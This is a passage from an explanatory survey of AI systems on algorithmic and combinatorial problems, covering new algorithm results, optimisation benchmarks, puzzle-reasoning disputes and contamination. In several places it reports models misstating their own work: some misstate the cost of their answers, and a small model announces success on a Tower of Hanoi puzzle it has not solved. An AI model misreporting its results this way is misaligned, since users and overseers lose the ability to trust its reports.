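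Anyone can verify such a scheme by expanding the 48 products and checking that they combine into the right 16 entries. Identifying exactly what was new is harder. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd published a method that also needs 48 multiplications, but it depends on the rule $ab = ba$, which fails when $a$ and $b$ are matrices. AlphaEvolve's scheme does not need that rule, so a program can apply it to blocks within blocks, saving about 2% of the multiplications at each level. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the six levels together save 11.6%. A few weeks later Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic found a scheme with 48 multiplications that needs no complex numbers.

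For very large matrices, theorists care about the exponent, the power of $n$ at which the number of steps grows. Applying the 48-multiplication scheme repeatedly gives an exponent of $\log_4 48$, or about 2.79, compared with 2.81 for Strassen's. Other methods had already gone much lower, but in more than three decades the best exponent fell only from about 2.376 to 2.371. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) further refined the leading approach by reformulating the optimisation problem at its core. Two months later, an internal OpenAI model reached 2.25 using what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a completely different approach.

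### 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of $n$ whole numbers add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the list, fixes one number and looks for two others that cancel it. In the list −8, −3, 1, 2, 5, 7, for example, with −8 fixed, the other two must add up to 8. The smallest and largest of the rest, −3 and 7, add up to only 4, so the method moves up from −3 to 1 and finds 1 + 7 = 8. When a sum is too large, it moves down from the larger number instead. This search takes about $n$ steps for each fixed number, so checking all $n$ numbers takes about $n^2$ steps.

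All-pairs shortest paths, or APSP, asks for the shortest distance between every two points in a network, like the table of distances between towns in a road atlas. The textbook method takes each point $k$ in turn and checks whether going through it shortens any route:

$$d(i,j) \leftarrow \min\{\,d(i,j),\; d(i,k) + d(k,j)\,\}.$$

With $n$ choices for each of $i$, $j$ and $k$, this takes about $n^3$ steps.

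Neither problem is NP-hard, and both textbook methods are fast compared with any known algorithm for NP-hard problems. But decades of work had produced only gains too small to lower the exponents of 2 and 3. Theorists came to assume that nobody could lower them, and showed that many other problems were at least as hard. Anyone who proved a problem as hard as 3SUM had a good reason to stop looking for a much faster algorithm. The assumption had little support. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a draft from about two years earlier that gives only two reasons for believing it, which are that many people had tried and failed to lower the exponents and that the writer thought it was true.

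In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams showed in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* that the assumption was false for both problems. Their algorithms have exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP when the inputs are whole numbers no larger than some fixed power of $n$.

Earlier theorists had shown how to convert both problems into a question about triangles in a network, which can be answered by multiplying an $N \times D$ matrix by a $D \times N$ matrix, where $D$ is much smaller than $N$. The product has $N^2$ entries, so computing all of it takes at least $N^2$ steps. Answering the triangle question requires only some of the entries, say $N^2/\sqrt{D}$, but computing those one at a time takes $D$ steps each, or $N^2\sqrt{D}$ in total. The new algorithm takes about $N^2/D^{0.063}$ steps. It starts from a multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published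 in 1982 and leaves out the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries.

Claude, Anthropic's model, discovered this algorithm and also verified the main results in Lean. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who are leading experts on matrix multiplication, worked to understand the algorithm, simplified and strengthened it, derived further consequences and made the presentation accessible. They mention in a footnote that they had tried the same kind of approach with other algebraic identities, without success. The approach worked with an identity that Arnold Schönhage had published in 1981. As in Baek's inventory problems, the model picked the right idea out of a large literature, but here two of the people who knew that literature best had looked without finding it.

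If problem A can be converted into problem B, a faster algorithm for B also gives a faster algorithm for A. Theorists built these conversions to show that problems were hard, but the same conversions now give faster algorithms for many of those problems at once, including tree edit distance, which biologists use to compare RNA structures.

### What the exponents mean in practice

If constants are ignored, the new 3SUM algorithm is faster than the textbook method by a factor of $n^{2 - 1.9992} = n^{0.0008}$, which is a gain of about 1.7% for a billion numbers. At a billion steps a second, the textbook method would take about 32 years, and the new algorithm would save roughly six months. For shortest paths among a million points, the factor is $(10^6)^{0.0005}$, a gain of about 0.7%. The new 3SUM algorithm would halve the running time only for lists of at least about $10^{376}$ numbers, far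 more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

The constants would probably wipe out even these gains, making the algorithm useless to a delivery firm. An exponent describes how fast the work grows and leaves out any fixed multiple, so an algorithm that takes $1{,}000 \times n^{1.9992}$ steps has the same exponent as one that takes $n^{1.9992}$. The theorem about thin matrices gives some idea of the sizes involved. Its main form requires $N$ to be at least $D^{18}$, so matrices just 10 entries wide would need at least $10^{18}$ rows, far more than any computer can store.

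The exponents soon fell further. Big O Speedrun, a public tracker of such results, marks each as claimed, human-verified or Lean-verified. By 11 October it listed a Lean-verified exponent of 1.962 for 3SUM. At that exponent, searching a billion numbers would take less than half as long as with the textbook method, again ignoring constants.

The tracker also shows why the size of an improvement is a poor guide to its importance. The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, had taken about $n \log n$ steps since the 1960s. OpenAI's October result lowered the power of the logarithm from 1 to $1 - 10^{-13}$, and within five days a Lean-verified entry had lowered it to $1 - 0.00102$. The second reduction is ten billion times larger, but it saves only about 0.3% of the steps for a billion data points. The first result matters more to theorists because it broke a barrier that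 had stood for some sixty years. Similarly, the 3SUM algorithm with an exponent of 1.9992 matters more to them than the improvement to 1.962, because it overturned an assumption that supported much of the field.

### Minimum spanning trees

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, such as the shortest set of cables joining a group of villages. Any method has to read all $m$ possible links, so it needs at least a number of steps proportional to $m$. A method from 1995 achieves this on average by making random choices. Without random choices, the best method took about $m \times \alpha$ steps, where $\alpha$ is a function that grows extremely slowly. Cristian's *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?* explains that $\alpha$ is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist.

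For decades, nobody knew whether $\alpha$ could be removed. Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) removed it on 23 November 2026 in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their account, which says that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the three researchers contributed very little to them. They carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

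The practical gain is at most a factor of about four and probably nothing, since the new method may have larger constants. But as evidence about AI, this result has an advantage over most of the others because three university researchers got it from a model that other people can use. Anyone who doubts the model's abilities can test it on a problem of their own. Others are already working this way. Two days later, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) gave an almost-linear-time method for finding shortest paths from one starting point, with proofs in Lean and an acknowledgement of help from AI.

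### Proofs about what algorithms cannot do

Some of the autumn's proofs concern limits on algorithms, which no collection of instances can measure. The Max-Cut problem is to split the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8% of the optimum. The unique games conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that guaranteeing more is NP-hard, and it implies similar limits for many other optimisation problems. OpenAI's internal model proved the conjecture. A heuristic can still reach 99% on every instance in a benchmark, because the theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers all instances.

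This proof is also the best evidence that AI systems can produce new ideas, which Sun and colleagues had found lacking in their CO-Bench tests. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code", unlike either of the two constructions researchers had used before, though she found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help.

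Another result concerns the simplex method, which many solvers use for linear programs, optimisation problems that have linear constraints and don't require whole-number answers. The constraints define a shape with flat sides, and the method walks along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best one. Theorists had hoped that a short walk always exists. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November an OpenAI model proved that no fixed power of the shape's size can limit the length of the shortest walk for every shape. The same batch of papers includes a new algorithm for linear programs that is "strongly polynomial", which means that the size of the numbers in the problem doesn't affect how many steps it takes. The simplex method remains fast on most real problems, so the disproof gives firms no reason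 to stop using it.

None of this makes NP-hard problems easy. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, observes that OpenAI's October results bring nobody closer to settling whether fast algorithms for them exist. OpenAI and Anthropic have since refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which makes the stronger claim that some of these problems take exponential time to solve. In response, Aaronson lowered his confidence that no fast algorithms exist from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% after a proof about a related question.

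### Failed attempts and chosen problems

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, summarise the complaints that the mathematician Terence Tao made about such discoveries in a 2026 lecture. Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often don't disclose what an attempt cost or how much human experts steered it. Part of a "new" solution may already have been in the literature. The first complaint applies to OpenAI's release of ten results in August. The company put the cost of each at under $2,000 but, as Willison (2026) pointed out, did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

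The October release was more open. *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced 372 sets of results, a success rate of about 9.3% if partial solutions are included. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved. Counting only those lowers the rate to about 5.9%. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

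OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000 including the failures, which is still much less than years of a mathematician's salary.

The release also bears on the argument that scores mostly reflect search effort and set-up. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. There was no code evolution loop, so the results must be due mostly to the model. However, three hours of reasoning can include a lot of trial and error, and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results.

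Other objections remain. OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems itself, so the 9.3% applies only to that list. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%, and it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the choice of problems and how much from the effort spent on each one. The model is also internal, so outsiders cannot rerun the failures or test it on their own list. The November papers were a step back in openness, since Faisal reports that OpenAI disclosed neither the computing used nor the amount of human steering.

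A count of solved problems also gives a famous question the same weight as an obscure one. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) contrasts the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November using internal Claude models, with ten little-known problems that OpenAI had announced as solved a year earlier.

Checking proofs takes more human judgement than the case for this view implies. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, points out that a translation error can make that statement differ from the intended theorem. A person therefore has to compare the two, though that is much less work than checking the whole proof.

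### Fixed lists of open problems

People who favour this kind of evidence can answer many of these objections by fixing the list of problems in advance and publishing every result. The research group Epoch AI does this with its benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems and a newer one, FrontierMath Erdős. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose 68 problems for their interest and difficulty from 652 that were associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and still open in August 2026. Each AI system has to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, without human help and with a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

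This result is compatible with OpenAI's 9.3%. The Erdős problems were deliberately chosen to be hard, and GPT-6 Astra is a different model from the internal one. Also, with only two successes out of 68, the underlying rate for similar problems could be anywhere from below 1% to about 10%.

Scores this low also do little to distinguish between systems. Four of the five tied at zero, although they surely differ in ability, and a system that nearly solves a problem gets no credit. The list will also become less useful over time. Once somebody publishes a solution, later models may have been trained on it, and the problems that remain will tend to be the hardest. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that a fixed list doesn't remove the possibility that an answer was already in the literature.

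First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, avoids the scores near zero by using problems known to have solutions of at most 12 pages. In October 2026 five systems each had 24 hours for ten such problems, and 30 experts graded the anonymised answers. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, an academic team's system built on the same model, solved nine for $1,888, about 50 times as much. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none. These results separate the systems far better than the Erdős list does, but the test lacks the view's main attraction because people had already solved every problem.

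Both tests consist of questions in mathematics and statistics, so neither gives a success rate for finding faster algorithms. Big O Speedrun is closer in subject, listing standard problems with the best known bound for each, but it records only improvements, not failed attempts.

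## Whether models solve these problems by reasoning or by writing programs

A correct new proof is clearly a piece of reasoning, but most combinatorial benchmarks require a schedule, a route or a program, and researchers disagree about whether producing one takes reasoning. Some say a model reasons when it picks a suitable algorithm and gets the details right. Others say it reasons only when it works through a problem step by step without outside help. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (2026) takes the second view, arguing that handing the search to a solver often improves accuracy but moves away from end-to-end reasoning.

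### Five jobs on two presses

Suppose a print shop has two identical presses and five jobs. Jobs A and B take three hours each, and C, D and E take two hours each. The shop wants to finish everything as early as possible.

A model that answers directly might write "A and B on one press, the rest on the other", a schedule that takes six hours. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model compared all 32 assignments, used the fact that 3 + 3 = 2 + 2 + 2, or guessed.

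A model might write a heuristic program that always gives the longest remaining job to the press that will be free first. The program puts A and B on different presses, then adds C and D, and starts E after five hours, so the shop finishes after seven hours, 16.7% longer than the optimum. But the same program would schedule 50,000 jobs almost instantly, and with that many short jobs its schedule would usually be very close to optimal.

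A model that writes a formulation gives each job $j$ a variable $x_j$, which is 1 for the first press and 0 for the second. With $L = 3x_A + 3x_B + 2x_C + 2x_D + 2x_E$ hours of work on the first press and $12 - L$ on the second, the problem is to minimise $T$ subject to

$$L \le T, \qquad 12 - L \le T.$$

An exact solver returns $T = 6$ and proves that nothing better exists.

The proof shows only that the schedule is optimal for the problem as formulated. If the shop had also promised to deliver A and B within three hours, they would have to go on different presses. The formulation would then need the constraint $x_A + x_B = 1$, and the best finishing time would rise to seven hours. A model that overlooked the promise would still produce a six-hour schedule and a proof that it was optimal, but the shop couldn't use that schedule. The simple heuristic happens to give the right answer of seven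 hours.

### Scores for direct answers

NPHardEval, an early test of direct answers from 2024, sorted its problems by complexity class. Jiang and colleagues count five combinatorial tasks in it. Reports from that period found that models rarely solved such problems. Models released up to the end of 2025 did much better on NLCO, the later suite of 43 problem types. The table shows the percentage of instances for which they gave a feasible answer and the percentage for which they gave an optimal one.

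| Model | Small: feasible | Small: optimal | Medium: feasible | Medium: optimal | Large: feasible | Large: optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.8 | 91.6 | 97.5 | 76.8 | 95.4 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 90.9 | 98.0 | 72.8 | 95.5 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 98.7 | 88.2 | 96.8 | 69.1 | 92.9 | 54.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 93.4 | 72.1 | 86.1 | 47.7 | 78.5 | 31.1 |

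The two DeepSeek rows are the best evidence that written reasoning helps. With reasoning on, the model wrote about five times as much on large instances and found the optimum far more often, although the extra writing did not fully make up for the instances' size.

GPT-5.1's success rate also depended on the type of problem. It found the optimum on 94% of tasks about choosing sets, 58% of tasks about networks, and only 56% of tasks where the objective depended on the worst part of the answer. The print shop problem is of this last type. Its finishing time depends on the busier press, so one misplaced job can make the whole schedule suboptimal.

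*ConstraintBench* reports less favourable results for models of about the same age. The best model tested, GPT-5.2-pro, gave feasible answers on 65.0% of the 200 tasks. In the crew assignment domain, a model has to divide workers' hours among tasks while meeting requirements for coverage, qualifications and balanced workloads. Averaged over all six models, only 0.8% of answers in this domain were feasible.

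The test itself may have caused some of these failures. In project planning, all six models made tasks too short on nearly every problem. In bin packing, the most common error was to use a bin that did not exist, such as "b2-1". The benchmark's makers attribute these errors to models misunderstanding the problem's structure and inventing names. But when models from three companies make the same mistake almost every time, the wording or the required answer format could be partly responsible. The label "b2-1" looks like an attempt to name one particular bin of type b2. Other errors are harder to blame on the test, such as planning vehicle routes without regard to customers' delivery times.

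Each model also misstated the cost or profit of its own answer on 20 to 34 of the 200 tasks. A firm that used direct answers would need a separate program to check them, even when the model sounded certain.

Both tests use only problems that have a solution. *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also included impossible ones. One task was to colour the points of a network with three colours so that linked points always differ. GPT-5.2 was right on 99.8% of the impossible networks but on only 5.9% of the possible ones, because it called nearly everything impossible. Its overall accuracy was 50.4%, about the same as random guessing.

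In the same study, a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters learned from thousands of labelled examples to fit one network inside another, a problem that arises in quantum computing. It wrote no intermediate steps and was right 98.5% of the time, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.2. Training on one type of problem can evidently replace visible reasoning on that type, so a good direct answer may not demonstrate step-by-step reasoning.

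### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known dispute about direct answers began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). Six Apple researchers tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles. They could make each puzzle larger, which lengthened the solution without changing the rules. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond some size. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were far from their output limit. The researchers thought this might indicate "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

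Most of the argument concerned the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of $n$ discs sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a disc on a smaller one. To free the largest disc, the player must first move the other $n - 1$ to the spare peg, and afterwards must move them back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

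$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1,$$

which is 7 for three discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

Planning these moves is easy with a rule that works for any number of discs. The player alternates between moving the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. A model that fails on fifteen discs may therefore have no plan, or it may have one and make a mistake while writing out thousands of moves.

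*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, argued that the models had run into output limits. At roughly ten tokens per move, a solution for 15 discs needs about 328,000 tokens, but the Apple tests allowed 64,000, so no model could have written it out in full. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all puzzles with more than 12 discs.

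The length limit does not explain the failures on eight discs, where the final list needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models choose to stop early. But stopping early would only leave moves out, and in the Apple tests the first illegal move on eight discs typically came at around move 40 of 255. *BeyondBench* (2025) shows a similar failure by a small Qwen model on seven discs. The model made 22 correct moves, then an illegal one, and announced success at move 63, although the puzzle needs 127.

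Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, each time starting from the current position. The model still began to fail at about eight discs, so output length was only part of the problem. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving discs back and forth without making progress.

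### Small errors in long answers

A sudden collapse can also occur without any change in how well a model handles each move. If each move is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole solution is right with probability $p^{2^n - 1}$.

| Accuracy per move | 6 discs | 8 discs | 10 discs | 15 discs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 53% | 8% | 0.003% | almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 94% | 77% | 36% | almost 0% |
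| 99.99% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 4% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time solves about half of the six-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzles and almost none of the ten-disc ones, even though its accuracy per move is the same in both.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports the explanation that models fail on long solutions because small random errors build up. In its experiment, models had to give the first moves of a ten-disc puzzle, with the discs labelled in random order so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of moves grew, and the curve matched the one that accumulated errors would produce.

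Shojaee and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence against a harmless explanation for the collapse. The models did no better when they were given the algorithm and only had to follow it. DeepSeek-R1 also still collapsed when it always chose its most likely next token, which removes the randomness from its output. Neither result rules out accumulating errors, because a model that has the algorithm and runs without randomness can still occasionally get a disc's position wrong. The results do show that these models could not reliably carry out a long procedure by writing out each step.

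*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a sceptical article in Communications of the ACM, concedes that many people also fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, but argues that people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations without mistakes. That is a fair criticism of a model working alone, but a model that can run a program can use a computer for these calculations, just as a person can.

### The river crossings

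In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The original Apple tests included versions with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which are impossible to solve. The scorer counted every attempt at these versions as a failure.

The researchers dropped those cases but stood by their conclusion, since their models had already failed with three pairs and a two-person boat, a puzzle that takes only 11 crossings. Not all models shared this failure, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs. It also solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-person boat, and struggled mainly with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

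The length of a solution is a poor measure of how much planning it takes. The 100-pair puzzle is easy because a short pattern solves it in 197 crossings. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across, so nobody is ever separated from their own agent. With five pairs and a boat for three, no such pattern works, and the solver has to search among arrangements that mostly break the rule.

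### Newer models and the code reply

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026) extends the approach to nine puzzles and to newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, and still finds limits as the puzzles grow. None of the puzzle studies tested the models that produced the autumn's proofs. Those proofs make it hard to argue that models face a general barrier to reasoning, but they don't show that the same models could write out 32,767 moves without an error.

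Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for fifteen discs. This tests the plan without requiring the models to write out every move. They succeeded with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm estimate. Shojaee and colleagues object that standard programs for the puzzle are probably in the training data, so a model may recall a correct one. They compare using tools to a student using software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to test understanding.

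The objection is strong for the Tower of Hanoi, whose solution appears in many textbooks, but much weaker for a new contest problem, because no finished program exists for the model to recall. Also, unlike the teacher, a firm doesn't know the answer and wants to find it.

### Plain formulations against custom algorithms

A model that is allowed to write programs can design the whole search itself or describe the problem to an existing solver. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared these choices on 100 combinatorial problems with 4,577 instances. For 58 of the problems, any answer that meets the constraints is correct, while for the other 42 the answer must also be optimal.

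For each problem, a model wrote one program to handle every instance. The program could be a complete algorithm in plain Python. Alternatively, it could state the constraints for CP-SAT, an exact solver in the free OR-Tools package, using either Python or MiniZinc, a language made for stating constraints. Each program had 256 seconds per instance. The table shows the percentage of instances solved correctly when the prompt asked only for a correct program, with the percentage of returned answers that were correct in brackets.

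| Route | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 29.1 (60.9) | 63.4 (81.2) | 60.6 (85.6) |
| Python with CP-SAT | 43.9 (83.9) | 70.2 (89.3) | 71.6 (87.8) |
| MiniZinc with CP-SAT | 30.0 (88.8) | 52.2 (92.4) | 54.4 (92.5) |

Every model solved the most instances with Python and CP-SAT. Plain Python programs were the most likely to return a wrong answer as if it were right. MiniZinc programs returned fewer answers, but they were the most reliable, perhaps because the language rejects some faulty formulations before the solver starts. The CP-SAT and MiniZinc programs use the same solver, so the gap between them probably reflects how well the models know each language.

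A second prompt also asked the models to make their programs efficient. This barely helped the stronger models and harmed the weakest. DeepSeek's score with CP-SAT fell from 43.9% to 36.5%, and the share of its returned answers that were correct fell from 83.9% to 67.8%. On the two Python routes, the typical speed-up was close to zero, and the programs written for efficiency were slower on between 40% and 63% of the instances that both versions solved.

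In the print shop problem, an attempt to speed up the search can go wrong. A model might reason that 12 hours of work on two presses takes six hours, and tell the solver to consider only schedules with $T \le 6$. This limit is valid in the original problem, but once A and B have to go on different presses, the best time is seven hours and the solver will report that no schedule exists. Wang, Song and colleagues found unproven limits of this kind in 13.5% of the CP-SAT programs written for efficiency. On the affected problems, these limits were associated with a drop of 6.7 percentage points in DeepSeek's accuracy but a gain of 2.8 points for GPT-5.3-Codex, whose limits were more often correct.

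In plain Python, the models sometimes replaced a complete search with a quick approximation, similar to the longest-job-first rule. In MiniZinc, they often added redundant constraints to guide the solver. These constraints produced most of the real speed-ups and some of the worst failures, and the researchers could not predict which would happen.

The result supports a plain formulation as the safer default, but the test conditions favoured it. On the optimisation problems, an answer 1% from the optimum counted as wrong, which penalises heuristics because they are designed to find near-optimal answers. The models could revise their programs up to four times, but the feedback covered only crashes, output format and running time, not whether an answer was correct. The researchers also had to be able to check each instance against a reference solver. A general solver often runs out of time on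 the much larger instances in *FrontierOR*, and the bin-packing program that beat Gurobi did so by adding a specialised method. Custom search is therefore worth the risk mainly when a plain formulation is too slow and a separate program can check the answers.

### Tests of formulation and their answer keys

When models used a solver, the difficulty shifted to reading the problem correctly. Wang, Song and colleagues examined the twelve problems that accounted for most of one kind of error, in which the solver accepted an answer that broke the real constraints. The model had mistranslated the problem in every case. In 38% of cases, it had dropped one or two constraints from a long description, and in 16% it had applied the template of a familiar problem to a different one. Another 36% came from mismatched output formats between the model and the checking program, so some of the answers marked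 wrong may contain sound mathematics.

*Opti-Agent-Bench* (2026) describes a similar finding from OPT-Engine, a test with ten problem types and adjustable complexity. Models that could use a solver handled growing complexity better than models that reasoned only in text, and writing the constraints was the main bottleneck.

The early tests of this skill were easy. NL4Opt, a 2022 competition, had 1,101 elementary problems with linear constraints. *Grammar-Aware Literate Generative Mathematical Programming with Compiler-in-the-Loop* (2026) lists 289 of them as the test set. Later collections are harder but often small. ComplexOR has 37 problems, and IndustryOR has 100 from real industries. *TriVAL* (2026) introduced NL4COP, a set of 150 instances of 50 types, because the older tests contained few combinatorial problems.

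*NLData2Opt* (2026) gives the model a description and data and, unlike most of these tests, requires it to derive or predict some of the numbers that the formulation needs. A print shop, for instance, would have to use past records to estimate how long each job takes. The smaller models failed to write programs that ran, and the stronger ones, including Claude Opus 4.6, scored at most 0.77 on any type of task.

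Most formulation tests run the model's program and compare the final value with an answer key, so a correct formulation fails if the key is wrong. *ConstraintBench* cites reported data-quality problems in IndustryOR and another test, OptMATH, and uses Gurobi to compute its own reference answers. For NL4COP, two experts independently compared each description with its reference program and answer. A solver can't check whether a program matches its description, because it will return the exact optimum even when the formulation doesn't match the text.

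A faulty formulation can pass even when the answer key is correct. Suppose the print shop requires jobs C and D to share a press. The best schedule already puts them together, so the answer is six hours with or without the rule. A model that ignored the rule would pass the test but might fail on next week's jobs. Running each formulation on many instances, as *Formalize, Don't Optimize* does, makes a faulty one much less likely to pass by chance.

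### What each kind of score supports

A high score for direct answers applies only to problems of the type and size tested. A low score is a good reason not to let the model schedule anything unaided, but it is weak evidence that the model cannot plan, unless the test separates planning from transcription.

When a model writes its own algorithm, the score measures how well that program performs on the instances tested. The score can be evidence of the model's skill at designing algorithms if the problem was new and the model had few attempts, but it doesn't show that the program will always find the optimum, or even a feasible solution.

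A formulation score measures how faithfully a system translates a problem into mathematics, not how well it searches for a solution. The benchmark's name does not always show which skill a score measures. *OptSkills* (2026) uses the 2,150 largest NLCO instances, but its system writes a mathematical model and runs code, which NLCO's original rules forbid. Ranking its results with the direct answers would compare different skills.

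Most of these tests also fix in advance whether the model reasons or writes a program, whereas a person with a real problem has to choose. Choosing well takes judgement about the problem, which these tests can't measure. Baek's study was a partial exception, since it let GPT-5.6 Sol decide when to use exact methods.

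## Whether high scores come from remembered answers

A model that picks the right method may have judged the problem well, or it may have seen the solution in training. Researchers call a benchmark contaminated when its problems, answers or source papers appear in the model's training data. Shojaee and colleagues raised this possibility about the Tower of Hanoi, and it applies to any benchmark built from public material. How much contamination matters depends on what the model remembers.

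### Instances, algorithms and records

A benchmark score is most misleading when the model has memorised the answer to a particular public instance. TSPLIB, a library of travelling salesman problems, publishes optimal solutions for its maps. A model that had memorised the best tour for one map could score perfectly on it and still be unable to plan a route through any other set of cities, so its score would not predict how it handles new instances.

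Remembering an algorithm for a whole class of problems is ordinary expertise. The bin-packing program that beat Gurobi used column generation, which operations researchers also learn from books. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) shows the difference between remembering a method and remembering an answer on the 26-circle packing problem. Some programs in its experiments used hand-made layouts of circles in rows, and these did not exceed about 89% of AlphaEvolve's value. Others called an optimiser from SciPy, a standard Python library for scientific computing, and every run that finished above 99% used one. One run spent its first 437 rounds on hand-made layouts and reached a sum of radii of only 2.167. A model that could recite the coordinates of the record packing would not have needed hand-made layouts or an optimiser, so the high scores almost certainly came from knowing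 a good tool.

Published record constructions are a harder case. If a model remembers the record packing, matching the record shows nothing about its ability to search. Beating the record requires a new packing, but the model may have found it by making only small improvements to the old one.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) report an ambiguous result in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, which tests AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. One task was to build small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction was identical to a published one outside a three-dimensional slice of the grid, apart from trivial changes of variable. The researchers had not given it the paper, and they saw the match as a great example of the system finding deep structure. But the paper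 could still have been in its training data, so the model may have partly remembered the construction. AlphaEvolve's small improvements on the published sizes in other dimensions are better evidence of discovery.

### Does computational hardness prevent memorisation?

A problem that is hard to solve can have an answer that is easy to remember. Checking every subset of a sixty-item knapsack would take decades, but the answer is sixty yes-or-no choices, which fit on one line of text. Once somebody has published it, a model can remember it as easily as the answer to an easy problem. *HeuriGym* is therefore wrong to argue that its problems "resist memorization due to their computational hardness".

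Hardness does help when the instance is new, because then no published answer exists. But models can still remember algorithms, since the most famous hard problems also have the most widely published heuristics. The benchmark's selection rules excluded two NP-hard problems, the travelling salesman problem and Boolean satisfiability (a standard problem in logic), because models had probably memorised material about them.

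*HeuriGym* protects against remembered answers mainly through its withheld instances. Its limit of 1,000 citations is a crude filter for remembered algorithms, because a method from a paper with 900 citations is still well known. The benchmark's public repository also contains the expert programs used as references, so future models may train on them.

### Textbook problems in disguise

One way to test whether a model relies on familiar material is to reword a problem without changing its mathematics. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, 2025) did this with randomly generated instances of three problems: graph colouring with 4 to 9 points, the travelling salesman problem with 4 to 9 cities, and the knapsack problem with 4 to 24 items. Each instance was written in eight ways.

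The first version used textbook language, and three others were written as everyday stories. In one, graph colouring became the problem of holding as few birthday parties as possible without inviting two former partners to the same one. The remaining four versions inverted the rules of the first four. For the knapsack, the inverted task is to choose the items with the *least* total value that weigh at least a given amount. In the earlier three-item example, that amount is 6, the total weight of 16 minus the capacity of 10. The answer is item A alone, the only item the best packing leaves out.

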